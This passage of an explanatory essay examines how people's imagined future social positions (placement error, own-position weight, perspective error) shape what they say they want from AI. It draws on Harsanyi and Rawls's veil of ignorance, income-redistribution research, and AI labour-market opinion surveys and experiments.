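# How people's imagined social position affects what they say they want from AI

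## What an imagined position is and how it can distort a preference

When people say what kind of future with artificial intelligence (AI) they want, they usually picture their own life in it. They may imagine keeping or losing their job, owning part of a company that builds AI, or living on payments from the state. A respondent's imagined position is the place in a hypothetical society (income, job, ownership, dependence on services) that they assume for themselves when they answer. It can shape their answer even if they don't state it or notice it.

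Such answers have some political influence. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found strong support for regulation in all seven countries and a general preference for safety over innovation. According to the paper, public preferences increasingly shape which rules elected officials can credibly pursue, but researchers know little about how people's perceptions of AI's risks and consequences affect those preferences. Those perceptions include the social position a person expects to have.

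Suppose two people with the same values are asked whether a country should let companies deploy AI as fast as they can, or slow them down and spread the gains more widely. Both want ordinary households to live well, and both would accept the same amount of inequality for the sake of growth. One has savings in AI firms and expects the shares to pay for an early retirement. The other processes insurance claims and expects software to take over the work within a few years. The shareholder says fast and the claims handler says slow. If they swapped expectations, they would swap answers too. A pollster who counted this as a clash of values would be wrong, since they differ only in the position each expects to be in.

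### Three errors and their benchmarks

An imagined position can distort an answer in three ways, and a method that corrects one of them may leave the others untouched.

A placement error is a mistaken belief about where one would probably end up in the future described. If the claims handler's employer is going to keep the whole department and give only the dull half of the work to software, the fear behind the handler's answer is a placement error. The shareholder's confidence is also one if anyone with good information would expect the shares to fall. One's probable position has to be forecast, because the economy in question does not exist yet. Widespread optimism does not prove that people are wrong about their chances. Suppose 80 percent of respondents say that they will more likely than not land in the richer half of society. They can all be right if each of them has a 60 percent chance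 of getting there and each of the remaining 20 percent has a 10 percent chance, because the expected share in the richer half is then exactly one half.

Own-position weight is the extra weight a person gives to outcomes for their own position compared with outcomes for others. It is measured against an impartial view, in which everybody's outcome counts the same. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) imagined a man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist under it and expects he would be at best a minor official under socialism. The man may be right about his position, but Harsanyi calls this a personal preference. To express a moral preference, he would have to make a serious effort to disregard what he knows about his own prospects. Whether own-position weight is an error therefore depends on which kind of preference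 the question was meant to elicit.

Perspective error is a mistaken belief about what people in another position want or how life there feels. The benchmark for this error is the views of the people in that position. In Harsanyi's example, someone judging whether a diet heavy in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory has to consider whether the students like fish, not whether they like it themselves. The shareholder might accept that claims handlers will lose their jobs but assume that a monthly payment would make up for the loss, when the claims handlers would miss the work itself. Or the shareholder might imagine that the claims handlers would be miserable, when they would be glad to leave.

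### A worked example

A short formula shows where each error enters:

V = Σ pᵢ × uᵢ

A respondent choosing between two policies values each one at V = Σ pᵢuᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance they give to landing in social position i and uᵢ is the value of life in that position under that policy. They pick the policy with the higher V. A placement error is a mistake in the p's, and a perspective error is a mistake in the u for someone else's position. Own-position weight is the use of one's personal chances as the p's, where an impartial judge would weight each position by its share of the population. It involves no error in the p's or u's.

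This example divides a country into five groups of equal size and, for now, uses yearly income, in thousands, as a stand-in for how good life is.

| Group | Fast deployment | Shared deployment | Better off under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 40 | shared |
| Second | 30 | 45 | shared |
| Middle | 50 | 55 | shared |
| Fourth | 90 | 70 | fast |
| Top | 160 | 90 | fast |
| Mean | 70 | 60 | |

If people know their true places and vote for the higher income there, shared deployment wins by three groups to two. Now suppose everyone below the top group imagines being one group higher than they will be. The lowest group compares 30 under fast deployment with 45 under sharing, and the second compares 50 with 55, so both still choose sharing. The middle group compares 90 with 70 and switches, so fast deployment wins by three to two. The fourth group compares 160 with 90, but it already preferred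 fast deployment. Four-fifths of the population made the same mistake, but it changed the vote of only the middle fifth, who would lose from fast deployment in their true place and gain from it in their imagined one. The number of people who misplace themselves is therefore a poor guide to how much their mistakes change the result.

A smaller mistake can also change a person's vote. If someone in the middle group has a 50 percent chance of staying there, a 25 percent chance of rising one group and a 25 percent chance of falling one, fast deployment is worth 55 to them and shared deployment 56.25, so they vote to share. If they instead put the chance of rising at 30 percent and the chance of falling at 20 percent, the values become 58 and 57.5, and they vote for fast deployment. Hardly anyone could reliably forecast their career in an AI economy to within five percentage points.

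The weight voters give their own income can also change their vote. Suppose a middle-group voter gives weight w to their own income and 1 − w to the national mean. Fast deployment lowers this voter's income by 5 and raises the mean by 10, so they prefer sharing only if 5w is greater than 10(1 − w), or w is above two-thirds. The threshold is two-fifths for the second group and one-third for the lowest group, because they have more to lose. A middle-group voter who gives more than one-third weight to the national mean therefore votes for fast deployment, as does one who wrongly expects to rise. The vote alone doesn't show which reason a voter had, so a researcher who wants to know has to ask separately what position people expect to hold.

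### The veil of ignorance

In the thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, a person chooses a rule without knowing which position they will occupy under it, so their own position can't influence the choice. John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains his reasons by contrasting him with John Locke. Locke imagined people agreeing on a form of government while they knew their own wealth, sex and social class, and the agreement he considered legitimate limited political rights to a small class of propertied men. Rawls attributed this result to what people knew when they made the agreement, because those who know they are in a stronger position can press for terms that suit them. In his version, the people choosing know the general facts of economics and psychology, but not their own class,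 talents or values.

The idea has obvious appeal for anyone who has to choose rules for AI on behalf of people who disagree. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argued that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover true moral principles. In later experiments, respondents chose rules for an AI assistant from behind a partial veil of ignorance.

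In terms of the formula, the veil rules out personal p's. Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what should replace them. Harsanyi, who had used the same device in the 1950s before Rawls did, gave the chooser an equal chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each of the n members of society. V then becomes the average value of life in that society, and the chooser picks whichever arrangement has the higher average. With a population of fixed size this is a maximisation principle, a rule that seeks the largest total benefit, whoever receives it. Rawls accepted that equal chances would be reasonable if one used probabilities at all, but he objected to using probabilities that rest on no evidence. He had his parties look at the worst position under each arrangement and choose the arrangement in which that position is best. Decision theorists call this the maximin rule. It yields what Rawls called the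 difference principle, by which inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and it is an extreme case of a prioritarian principle, a rule that gives priority to helping those who are worst off. (Rawls ranked equal basic liberties and fair opportunity above it, so a table of incomes tests only part of his theory.)

In the five-group country every p is now one-fifth. Fast deployment wins on average income, by 70 thousand to 60 thousand, and shared deployment wins by the worst-off rule, by 40 thousand to 20 thousand. This is not a clean test of Harsanyi against Rawls, because Harsanyi averages utility, and another thousand a year presumably matters more to someone on 20 thousand than to someone on 160 thousand. A common way to model this is to let u be the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of value. Average log income is 3.98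 under fast deployment and 4.05 under shared deployment, equivalent to everyone earning 53.3 thousand and 57.4 thousand respectively. Harsanyi's chooser then picks shared deployment, as Rawls's does. With a gentler curve, the square root of income, fast deployment stays ahead by 7.83 to 7.66. So a person who picks shared deployment behind a veil may have no special concern for the worst off, and may just be maximising average utility in the belief that money does less for the rich.

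Where the two rules lead to different choices, Harsanyi thought that maximin's were absurd. In his example, someone must choose between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that they can take only if they fly there. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin has to take the New York job, however safe the plane. Harsanyi argued that choosing this way means behaving as if the worst case were nearly certain, and he saw no rational ground for such a belief about one's place in society. The same problem appears in the policy example if a third policy pays every group exactly 41 thousand. Under the worst-off rule, this policy beats shared deployment because the worst-off group gets 41 thousand instead of 40, although four-fifths of the country would be poorer. The *Original Position* entry mentions an intermediate position,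 Lara Buchak's proposal that people behind the veil would give extra weight to the least advantaged without maximising their share regardless of what others lose.

Rawls has the stronger argument on a different point, which is whether to accept people's desires as they are. Behind Harsanyi's thin veil, the chooser does not know who they are but knows everyone's desires and counts them unchanged. If segregation has taught part of a population to want segregated services, an impartial sum of everyone's wishes will include that prejudice. Rawls's thicker veil also hides people's present desires and the state of their society, so that the chosen principles can be used to criticise those desires. Questions about AI raise the same issue in a milder form, since what people want from a technology depends partly on what they are already used to.

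Neither Harsanyi's nor Rawls's choice of p's protects against perspective error, which is an error in the u's. Harsanyi's chooser must imagine living in another person's circumstances with that person's tastes. He held that this is possible in principle because the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so I would want what you want if I had your upbringing and biology. But he conceded that in practice such comparisons are often considerably wrong. In the log version of the example, an impartial chooser might wrongly believe that the two lowest groups would feel no worse under fast deployment than under sharing, because people get used to things. The average for fast deployment would then rise from 3.98 to 4.20, above the 4.05 for sharing. Even with every p set fairly at one-fifth, the chooser would pick a policy that two-fifths of the country would feel as a serious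 loss. Rawls's parties avoid some of this guesswork by comparing only what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which people need whatever their aims. As a result, they cannot take account of how differently people value those goods.

### When a position effect is no error

A good answer can still reflect the respondent's position, because people know things about their own circumstances that nobody else does. The claims handler knows which parts of the job a program could do, how long the family savings would last and whether there is other work in town, all of which an impartial outsider would have to guess.

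Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, treat the veil as a practical tool and describe cases where it helps and where it does harm. Orchestras that had musicians audition behind a screen raised the share of women among their players. But a formula that predicts reoffending without regard to gender tends to overestimate the risk that women pose, since women reoffend less often than men with similar records, and courts that rely on it can detain women needlessly. Gender helps predict reoffending, though it has no bearing on how well a person plays. An imagined position can likewise be either relevant or irrelevant to what someone is asked. For example, someone who uses a wheelchair and wants driverless taxis has a need that would be missed if the question left out all personal detail.

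Self-interest is also a legitimate reason to want something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rawls as holding that it is good that people value their own purposes and commitments more than other people's, because these commitments give meaning to their lives, and that justice should regulate this tendency and not discourage it. In the example, people in the lowest group have no duty to vote for 20 thousand over 40 thousand just because the mean would be higher. If a pollster asks people what would be best for them, own-position weight is what the pollster asked for. Placement error still distorts the answer, because voters who misjudge where they will land fail to serve even their own interests. If the pollster asks what would be best for the country, own-position weight is a distortion too.

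Even when everyone has placed themselves correctly, adding up self-interested votes does not produce an impartial judgement, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter stands to gain or lose. In the example, the three lower groups gain 40 in total from sharing (20, 15 and 5) and the two upper groups lose 90, but the vote count doesn't reflect these amounts. Depending on how u is drawn, this either is a defect of the vote or happens to give the right result. The count also leaves open whether the people directly affected by a policy should count for more than the rest, which is for those who govern with such results to decide.

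### Older research on expected income and misjudged rank

Economists encountered imagined positions long before anyone polled the public about AI. In most democracies, voters do not choose to tax everyone in proportion to income and share out the proceeds, even though more than half of them earn less than the mean and would gain from this in a simple model. One old explanation is that these lower earners expect to move up the income scale. The economist Arthur Okun recalled that blue-collar workers protested fiercely in 1972 when Senator George McGovern proposed confiscatory taxes on large estates, apparently because they wanted great wealth to remain possible.

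Bénabou and Ok (2001) proved in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* that this story can hold even when poor voters are realistic about their prospects. It requires that expected future income rise with present income, but by less and less as present income increases. Suppose three people earn 10, 40 and 100, with a mean of 50, and can expect to earn 25, 47 and 60 in the next period, with a mean of 44. The person earning 40 starts below the mean and can correctly expect to finish above it. Luck then spreads actual incomes out again, so the society need not become more equal.

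Bénabou and Ok also looked for the effect in American data, using a household panel that tracked movements between tenths of the income distribution from 1969 to 1976 and from 1979 to 1986. In both starting years, about 64 percent of people had less than the mean income, but about 51 percent could rationally expect an income above the mean about two decades later. That majority disappeared when they used five-year averages of income to reduce measurement error, and slightly more than half of the population still had expected incomes below the mean after 21 years. The effect also assumes that voters do not mind risk. A tax that shares income insures people against a fall in their own, and when Bénabou and Ok gave voters an aversion to risk at the low end of the usual estimates, support for long-run sharing grew with the time horizon. In the earlier data, it reached 69 percent using five-year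 averages and 81 percent using annual incomes.

The middle-group voter with a 30 percent chance of rising and a 20 percent chance of falling fits this pattern. They prefer fast deployment when judging by expected income, but sharing when judging by expected log income. So hoping to rise is not in itself a placement error, and even a well-founded hope may be a weak reason to vote against sharing.

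People also often misjudge their present position. *Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (Cruces, Pérez Truglia and Tetaz, 2012) reports a survey of 1,100 households in Greater Buenos Aires in March 2009. Interviewers asked respondents how many of Argentina's 10 million households had a lower income than theirs. Only about 15 percent placed themselves in the right tenth of the distribution, while some 30 percent placed themselves too high and 55 percent too low. On a ten-point scale, the poorest fifth put themselves at 4.6 on average and the richest fifth at 6.5. Some of this clustering towards the middle is built into the scale, since people at the very bottom can only err upwards. But a household's rank within its own locality also predicted where people placed themselves, even after allowing for their actual income, so people seem to judge their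 national position by comparison with their neighbours. This link was weaker among people with friends from all social classes.

The interviewers then told a randomly chosen part of the sample their true rank. Among those who had placed themselves too high, the correction raised support for government help to the poor (with money, food or a job) by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for background characteristics. The raw difference was only 0.03, small enough to be due to chance, but among people who had been wrong by more than one tenth the effect was larger and appeared even without adjustment. Those who learned that they were richer than they had thought did not change their views, although they should have wanted less redistribution if preferences simply followed rank. Cruces and colleagues suggest that richer and better-educated respondents may have trusted their own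 estimate over the interviewer's, or that support for redistribution varies little with rank in that part of the income distribution.

Beliefs about fairness also affect what people say they want. In *Not My Money to Touch*, Chen, Huang and Mo (2023) gave a nationally representative online sample in China stories of people who had grown rich through luck and timing during the country's move to a market economy. Readers of these stories became less willing to tax the rich, whether or not they felt under economic pressure. Support for helping the poor fell only among those who felt less pressure. Two people who answer a question about AI differently may therefore disagree about what those who gain from it deserve. A researcher has to measure imagined position before attributing the difference to it.

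Checking people's imagined positions is harder for AI than it was for income. Cruces and colleagues could compare each household's guess with national statistics, and Bénabou and Ok had records of how families had moved up or down the income distribution. For an economy reshaped by AI, researchers have only forecasts and respondents' own statements about where they expect to be.

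## Where people place themselves when surveys ask about a future with AI

Most of what researchers know about imagined positions in an AI economy comes from opinion surveys that ask people what AI will do to society and to them. Many more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect to lose their own. Most of the published figures don't show that people are misjudging their own position, even though not everyone can avoid losing out.

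### Expectations for oneself and for everyone else

In early 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT was released, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who had a job or were looking for one (*The End of Work Feels Near*, 2022). In both countries, more than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and about a tenth expected them to lower it. Just over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that automation would put them out of work within five years.

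Fear of mass unemployment and fear for one's own job were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.1 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Fear for one's own job was associated with features of the person's job and working life, such as past unemployment and, especially in the United States, routine tasks. These features did little to predict what people expected for the economy as a whole.

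American polls have since recorded a rise in both fears, about jobs in general and about one's own job. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of employed people worried about their own job rose from 21 to 30 percent. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 percent expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. *'I don't need help'* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports similar results from a Fox News poll of registered voters.

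Two other surveys from 2026 asked about more than job losses. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presents the eighth Global Dialogue, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries run with the Windfall Trust. Participants were recruited online through Prolific, and two-thirds were under 35. The project does not treat them as representative of any country. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* drew on a representative panel of 5,119 American adults and asked about AI's overall effect on society and on the respondent.

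| Survey | For everyone | For oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Arntz and colleagues, 2019 | over 50%: higher unemployment, no end date | just over 25%: concerned about unemployment within 5 years |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 70%: fewer job opportunities | 30% of employed people: concerned that AI may make their job obsolete |
| Fox News, in O'Brien and Sanders, March 2026 | about 60%: more jobs lost than created within 5 years | about 70% of employed voters: little or no concern for their current job |
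| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | 60%: fewer good jobs within 10 years | 40%: own job automated within 10 years |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 40%: negative effect on society over 20 years | 31%: negative effect on them over 20 years |

The size of the gap depends partly on the wording. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026, which O'Brien and Sanders also report, 18 percent thought it likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years. A month later, Quinnipiac asked about concern, and 30 percent said they were concerned. People can reasonably worry about something they don't think is likely.

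### Why the gap does not prove optimism

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac's business school, said of the poll that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. That may be true, but the percentages would look much the same if everyone had judged their own chances correctly.

In a hypothetical country of 100 workers, AI will eliminate 20 jobs over ten years and create none, and every worker faces the same 20 percent risk. All 100 should say yes if a pollster asks whether AI will reduce the number of jobs, and no if asked whether they will probably lose their own. The gap between the two answers is as wide as possible, even though every worker has judged the odds correctly.

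The same reasoning applies to the Global Dialogue's 60 and 40 percent. The 60 percent expect good jobs to become scarcer, even slightly, while the 40 percent expect AI to automate their own jobs within a decade. If the 40 percent are right, two-fifths of the respondents' jobs will be automated, which would surely make good jobs scarcer. One could therefore argue just as well that the respondents were too hopeful about the labour market as about themselves. The totals also don't show how many people gave both answers, which could be all of the 40 percent or none of them. The questions also concern different outcomes, since someone whose job disappears may find a better one, and someone who keeps their job may see its pay and conditions get worse.

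A percentage chance is more informative than a yes or no. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job within two years to generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The average answer was 20 percent, but 53 percent of workers who did not use AI in their job put the risk below 5 percent. The average can be high even when most people feel almost entirely safe, because a minority gives very high numbers.

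If American workers are right on average, a fifth of them will lose their jobs to generative AI within two years. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs in the more exposed occupations, and they conclude that the fears have not come true. So if workers misjudge their own position, they may well be too pessimistic. It is too early to be sure, because the researchers first put the question to all respondents, including those who don't use AI at work, in March 2026, and the two years end in 2028. Workers do seem to judge the ordinary risk of losing a job fairly well. In 2024 their average estimate for the following year was 13 percent, which Hartley and colleagues compare with an actual rate of 16 percent.

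Arntz and colleagues also thought that the people in their survey overestimated the danger. The quarter who were concerned about their own job exceeded the share of workers economists then considered at high risk of replacement, although the economists' estimates looked one or two decades ahead and the survey question only five years. But this again compares a worry with a probability. When asked how much of their work machines could do within ten years, fewer than 10 percent of respondents said 70 percent or more, close to the economists' estimates.

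To detect optimism about oneself, a survey would have to ask about people's own chances and people's in general, for the same outcome and period. For example, it could ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs to AI by 2030 and what share of all workers will. In a representative sample of workers, the two averages should be about equal. If the average for their own risk were much lower, people would be too hopeful about themselves or too gloomy about everyone else, though the survey would not show which.

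Pew's pair of questions from February 2026 comes closest to this, because both cover 20 years and use the same answer scale. The gap is modest. Forty percent expected a negative effect on society and 31 percent a negative effect on themselves, while 16 percent expected a positive effect on society and 23 percent a positive effect on themselves. The gap was at least as large among adults under 30, of whom 48 percent expected harm to society and 37 percent harm to themselves. This counts against the explanation that older people expect to have retired or died before the worst effects arrive. Another possible explanation is that some harms affect society without directly affecting most individuals. A retired teacher, for example, may fear what AI will do to elections and still expect their own life to go on much as before.

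### What AI experts expect

AI experts know more about the technology than most people, and many also stand to gain from it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts from the second half of 2024. Among the experts, 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 percent expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24 percent expected to benefit, 43 percent expected to be harmed and a third were unsure. The experts were also more hopeful about the country. Fifty-six percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public, and 39 percent expected fewer jobs, compared with 64 percent of the public.

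(The 43 percent who expected personal harm in 2024 and the 31 percent in 2026 do not show that fear has declined. In 2026 respondents could also answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, and 27 percent did.)

The public's greater pessimism about personal prospects is not a placement error just because experts expect better for themselves. Someone who presents papers at AI conferences may be right to expect a benefit, and a cashier may be right to expect harm. The experts' view of the country is a better candidate for a benchmark, but most of them work on AI itself, and people can know how a system works without knowing how employers will use it. McClain and colleagues found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and their figures describe only those who replied.

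The experts' answers also varied by gender and workplace, which expertise alone does not explain. Eighty-one percent of the men expected to benefit personally, compared with 64 percent of the women. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The people in companies may know their colleagues better, or they may have taken the job because they already trusted the industry. They may also find it uncomfortable to distrust their employer.

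The experts are more hopeful even though they don't expect AI to do less. Sixty-two percent of them foresaw fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a German study with similar results. In early 2023, Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios from a list of 71, such as AI tutoring students or deciding about life and death. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely to happen within ten years than the public did, but saw less personal risk and more benefit in them.

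The two groups also weighed risks and benefits differently. When judging a scenario overall, the experts gave expected benefit about three times as much weight as risk, whereas the public gave risk much more weight than the experts did. The groups may therefore disagree about how valuable the outcomes are (the uᵢ in V = Σpᵢuᵢ) as well as how likely they are (the pᵢ). If so, giving the public the experts' forecasts would remove only part of the disagreement.

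### Who people think AI will replace

People also have expectations about where others will end up. *Inequality Inertia Projected*, a conference paper from August 2026, reports a vignette experiment in which 8,141 Americans read short descriptions of people and judged how likely AI was to replace them. The researchers varied the details in the descriptions to find out which ones affected these judgments. Respondents saw workers with less education as more at risk than better-educated workers in the same occupation, so the difference cannot have come from a belief that AI will take over some occupations sooner than others. The paper calls this pattern inequality inertia and concludes that the public expects AI to reproduce today's hierarchy.

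The pattern was strongest among respondents of high socioeconomic status. It was also stronger among those who saw society as very unequal and those who had little contact with AI. The last result suggests that people who lack direct knowledge of AI fall back on what they know about society, where less-educated workers usually do worse.

If respondents apply the same reasoning to themselves, well-educated people will expect to stay near the top in an AI economy and less-educated people will expect to stay near the bottom. This placement error would differ from the one in the five-group country, where the hope of climbing changed the result of the vote. For example, a well-paid claims manager whom software is about to replace would still vote as a member of the fourth group. But the experiment tested how people judge others, and respondents may well make an exception for themselves.

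The expectation could also be correct. An employer who has to cut one of two similar jobs may let the less qualified person go. In 2019 almost 90 percent of the people surveyed by Arntz and colleagues expected automation to affect social groups unequally, and research on robots had by then found that low-skilled workers lost ground. The effects of generative AI may be distributed differently. Hartley and colleagues found high exposure and heavy use in architecture, engineering, business and finance, and low exposure in manual work and personal services. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities.

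### Questions about a society and questions about "you"

A survey question can give respondents a social position or leave it open. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a poll in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work. The largest group said that every citizen should own an equal share of the robots and AI systems, and even more wanted the companies' profits shared with the public. Broad sharing was also more popular than private ownership among Trump voters. Respondents preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

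Respondents are not told whether they own shares in this world, or what they live on. This differs from a veil of ignorance, behind which people know that they could turn out to be anyone. Here each respondent can imagine a position of their own, and the pollster does not learn which one. The poll therefore can't distinguish someone who chooses equal ownership because they expect to own nothing from a shareholder who chooses it out of fairness. Ramamurti noticed that middle-aged people were more evenly split between guaranteed jobs and basic income than younger and older people, and guessed that this was because more of them are working. That would be an effect of position, but the poll did not test it.

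The Global Dialogue offered a similar choice between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. Fifty-two percent preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and better conditions, and 39 percent preferred one with a guaranteed income in which work is no longer central. Guaranteed jobs were the more popular choice at every income level, and even among people in financial difficulty. But people in financial difficulty who also disliked their present job split about evenly. When asked why, supporters of guaranteed jobs often mentioned purpose, identity and social contact.

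People give a different impression when asked about their own job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most workers said they would leave their job if a guaranteed income matched their current salary. A fifth said they would stay even if it paid 120 percent of their salary.

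So people seem to want guaranteed jobs for society but want to be paid to leave their own. The answers are easier to reconcile given the position each question describes. Jacobs's respondents could leave one particular job while other people kept working, and many planned to stay active. Of those who valued work mainly for its status, 55 percent would start a business, look for another job or do something similar. In the Global Dialogue, the guaranteed jobs were better than most people's present ones, since only 27 percent said their current job met their own definition of a good job. People can want good work for everyone and also want to leave a mediocre job. The surveys also covered different countries and kinds of people, so the wording may explain only part of the difference.

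When the Global Dialogue asked respondents what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services and 10 percent chose cash. But 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56 percent said they distrusted their government. But the first question also prompts people to think as members of a community, and the second makes it easy for them to imagine receiving the money.

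The same kind of wording might explain why polls find strong support for some visions of an abundant future and much less for others. If a pollster asks "would you choose to live for ever in perfect health?", people can consider only themselves. If the pollster asks whether the world would be better if everyone could do so, they also have to think about crowding, inequality and what others would do with the time. This is only a hypothesis. Questions about long life and life without work differ in subject as well as wording, and some people reject any scenario they consider impossible. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to versions of the same proposal about either "you" or everyone.

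### Position, knowledge and values

Even when the question is worded identically, people in different positions differ in other ways that affect their answers. In the Global Dialogue, 59 percent of financially comfortable respondents believed that AI's benefits would reach them personally, compared with 40 percent of those who were struggling. Both groups may be judging their positions accurately, because people with money and good connections tend to gain first from new technology. The gap could also reflect where respondents live or what they have seen AI do. Wealth is not the whole explanation, since 80 percent of respondents in sub-Saharan Africa thought the benefits were likely to reach their region, the highest share of any region.

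People's knowledge of AI is especially hard to separate from their social position. Hartley and colleagues found that nearly half of American workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with about a fifth of those who had finished only high school or some college. On average, users put their risk of losing their job to it at 25 percent, and non-users at 18 percent. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, people who used AI for ten more hours a week put their risk 3.2 percentage points higher. People who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more fearful than people who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn how much of their job AI can do by using it. If they are right, a highly paid programmer who wants to slow AI down may be drawing on better information as well as protecting a salary. It is also possible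 that people who already feel threatened practise more with AI to keep up.

Political values influence expectations too. In the survey by Arntz and colleagues, Americans on the left were more worried than those on the right about overall unemployment, by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), and about unequal effects, by 0.5. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for income, education and type of job. Among Germans, left and right differed much less.

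People in the same economic position can also want different things from work. Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most in their job and found that a third valued the work for its own sake, 26 percent the pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of others and 17 percent the status. The proportions were similar for rich and poor, and for white-collar and blue-collar workers, so income is a poor guide to what a person would lose if AI took their job. Someone who works mainly for the pay could easily make a perspective error about a colleague who doesn't.

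Expectations and wishes may also influence each other. In Jacobs's data, workers who thought AI more likely to automate their job would leave it for a smaller guaranteed income. The threat may have made them willing to accept less, but Jacobs points out that pessimistic people might both expect to lose their job and settle for less. Researchers can adjust for measured differences, such as age and income, but not for unmeasured pessimism. To isolate the effect of an imagined position, they have to change what randomly chosen people expect for themselves and see whether their preferences also change.

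## Experiments that change the place people expect to have

Dollman's *AI Dislocation and Economic Ideology* (2025) reports the most direct attempt to change people's expected position, an experiment from mid-2024 that used a sham forecast. American respondents read that AI would reshape the distribution of income and that nobody could yet say who would win, since manual workers might do better than people with prestigious degrees. They then answered four questions about their occupation, their degree, whether they could work remotely and whether they dealt mostly with people or with data. An algorithm supposedly used the answers to calculate their prospects, but each person was randomly given one of two forecasts, with even odds. One was that people with their profile would probably move down the income distribution and lose prestige, and the other was that such people would end up at the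 top and gain prestige. Neither forecast mentioned their absolute standard of living.

Dollman then measured economic ideology in four ways. One question offered a choice between two taxes on the richest 1 percent. The higher would take an extra 50 percent of their income and bring the poor $100 million, while the lower would take an extra 10 percent and bring the poor $200 million. Anyone who chose the higher tax was willing to give the poor less in order to take more from the rich. Seven questions covered capitalist values, such as whether people get ahead through luck or hard work. Ten statements tested sympathy for socialism or free markets, and thirteen tested hostility towards people at the top of society.

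The two groups did not differ detectably on any of the four measures, and the small difference on capitalist values ran in the direction opposite to the one expected. But people who got good news were almost twice as likely as those who got bad news to call AI important and a force for good. News about their own prospects may have affected their view of what AI does for the world, as one would expect if people give their own position extra weight. The good news may also just have put people in a better mood. Dollman had no group that got no news, so the difference could come from good news raising opinions of AI or bad news lowering them.

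The sample is too small for the null result on ideology to mean much. Of the 204 people who entered the experiment, Dollman analysed the 178 who spent at least 15 minutes on it. With two groups of 89, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, which is larger than any average effect on policy preferences in the bigger experiments below. Dollman had also sent everyone who sided with Israel or the Palestinians to a different experiment, and those who remained were more moderate and less interested in politics.

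Many participants did not believe the forecast. Even among those who got good news, only 57 percent reacted positively and 23 percent reacted negatively. One participant suspected that the forecast was "fake and predetermined by the researchers", and this was nearly correct. Others were retired or close to it, so a forecast about the labour market was barely relevant to them. About a quarter of the sample was 55 or older, and excluding them leaves only about 134 people.

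Dollman did not ask respondents where they now expected to end up, so the forecast may not have changed their imagined position, or it may have changed that position without affecting their ideology. The ideology questions were also only distantly related to AI policy. In the five-group country, someone who learned that they would fall could switch from fast to shared deployment and still believe that hard work pays.

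### Telling workers about the risk in their own occupation

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) used a much larger sample and real survey figures. In March and April 2022, they asked 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54, all working or looking for work, how likely they were to lose their job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35 percent, and 38 percent of respondents put the risk above 50 percent.

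About half of the respondents received no further information. The others saw their own answer next to the average answer from workers in their occupation in a May 2020 survey. Some read that the average came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people in similar jobs, but the stated source made no clear difference. An average of 40 percent was bad news for someone who had put their own risk at 10 percent and good news for someone who had put it at 70.

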